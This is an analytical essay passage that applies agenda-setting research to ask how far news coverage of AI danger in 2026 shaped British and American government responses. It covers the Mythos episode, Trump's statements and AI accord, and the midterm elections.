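Research on politics and the media can help test how much news coverage contributed to a government's response. In *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power* (2006), the political scientists Stefaan Walgrave and Peter Van Aelst reviewed earlier studies and found conflicting results. They proposed that the influence of news depends on the issue, the kind of coverage and the political situation. They also separated *symbolic* responses, such as speeches and parliamentary questions, from *substantial* ones, such as laws and budgets. News tends to affect symbolic responses more easily. Studies had also found that news had less influence during election campaigns than at other times, plausibly because campaigning parties want to talk about issues they have already chosen.

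The Mythos case fits this pattern fairly well. Meetings, letters and speeches followed within days, while the American order took eight weeks and relied on voluntary cooperation. The subject was dramatic and hard for most people to observe directly, so news coverage could shape how important it seemed. But private briefings could have produced the same sequence, and the meeting on 7 April suggests that they did in Washington. News coverage better explains the timing in London, and Bailey's remark supports this.

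Mythos may also have sped up a substantial change in Britain. The Star reported in *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) that in April the Treasury Committee was criticising the Treasury for not committing to regulate major AI and cloud companies as critical suppliers to finance before the end of 2026. By 9 July Bailey expected the first decisions on critical suppliers within days. The committee had made its demand before the Mythos announcement, so parliamentary pressure explains the change at least as well as the news does.

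### Autumn 2026: a hoax, an accord and an election

The second case began on 28 July, before September's stories about AI danger, when more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The open letter asked the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. It may have contributed to September's coverage but can't have resulted from it. That month, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the estimates of human extinction that followed drew heavy attention, which critics found credulous. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call, as Axios recounts in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

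Trump's statements moved back and forth:

- **14 September.** Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*).
- **29 September.** Trump signed a set of voluntary commitments with AI companies, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?*
- **4 October.** Trump announced a task force on AI under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*).
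- **Early November.** Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*).
- **19 November.** Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

Coverage of the danger was already heavy when Trump called it a hoax, so it had not persuaded him by then. It may have persuaded him over the next fifteen days, but other events in September may also have influenced him. Company leaders had asked for action, and American and Chinese officials agreed after a summit to start a dialogue on AI (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). The accord also continued the voluntary approach of the June order. Companies had to agree to the accord's terms, so they almost certainly influenced its substance,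 whatever prompted the White House to act.

Company lobbying and news coverage are hard to separate here because executives made their case partly in public. When newspapers reported Amodei's call for a slowdown, they also carried a company's message to the government. The employees' letter asked for an international effort, which the accord did not provide. The dialogue with China came closer to that request.

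The midterm campaign is a better test of the news's influence. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. That list doesn't include human extinction, the subject of September's most prominent stories. This fits Walgrave and Van Aelst's finding that news has less influence during campaigns. Voters notice their electricity bills without reading about them, and candidates had reason to choose issues that already affected voters. The evidence isn't conclusive, since newspapers had covered jobs and data centres too.

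Strong AI laws became much more likely after Democrats won both houses of Congress in the election, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), an analysis in the newsletter Transformer, although they would still need Trump's signature. But according to the same analysis, AI did not decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. If so, coverage of AI can't have contributed much to the new majority.

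Coverage most plausibly affected the timing and prominence of officials' statements. Trump spoke repeatedly about AI danger over ten weeks, and the task force gave the subject a visible place in government. In Walgrave and Van Aelst's terms, these responses were mostly symbolic. The accord was more than symbolic because it led to deadlines. On 3 December the White House said that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

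Dated drafts of the accord and records of White House meetings would help researchers judge more firmly how the September coverage affected it. If officials and companies had settled the main terms before Coxon resigned, the coverage could have affected only the accord's timing and presentation. If they wrote the terms afterwards, researchers could compare each draft with the stories and company proposals of the preceding days.
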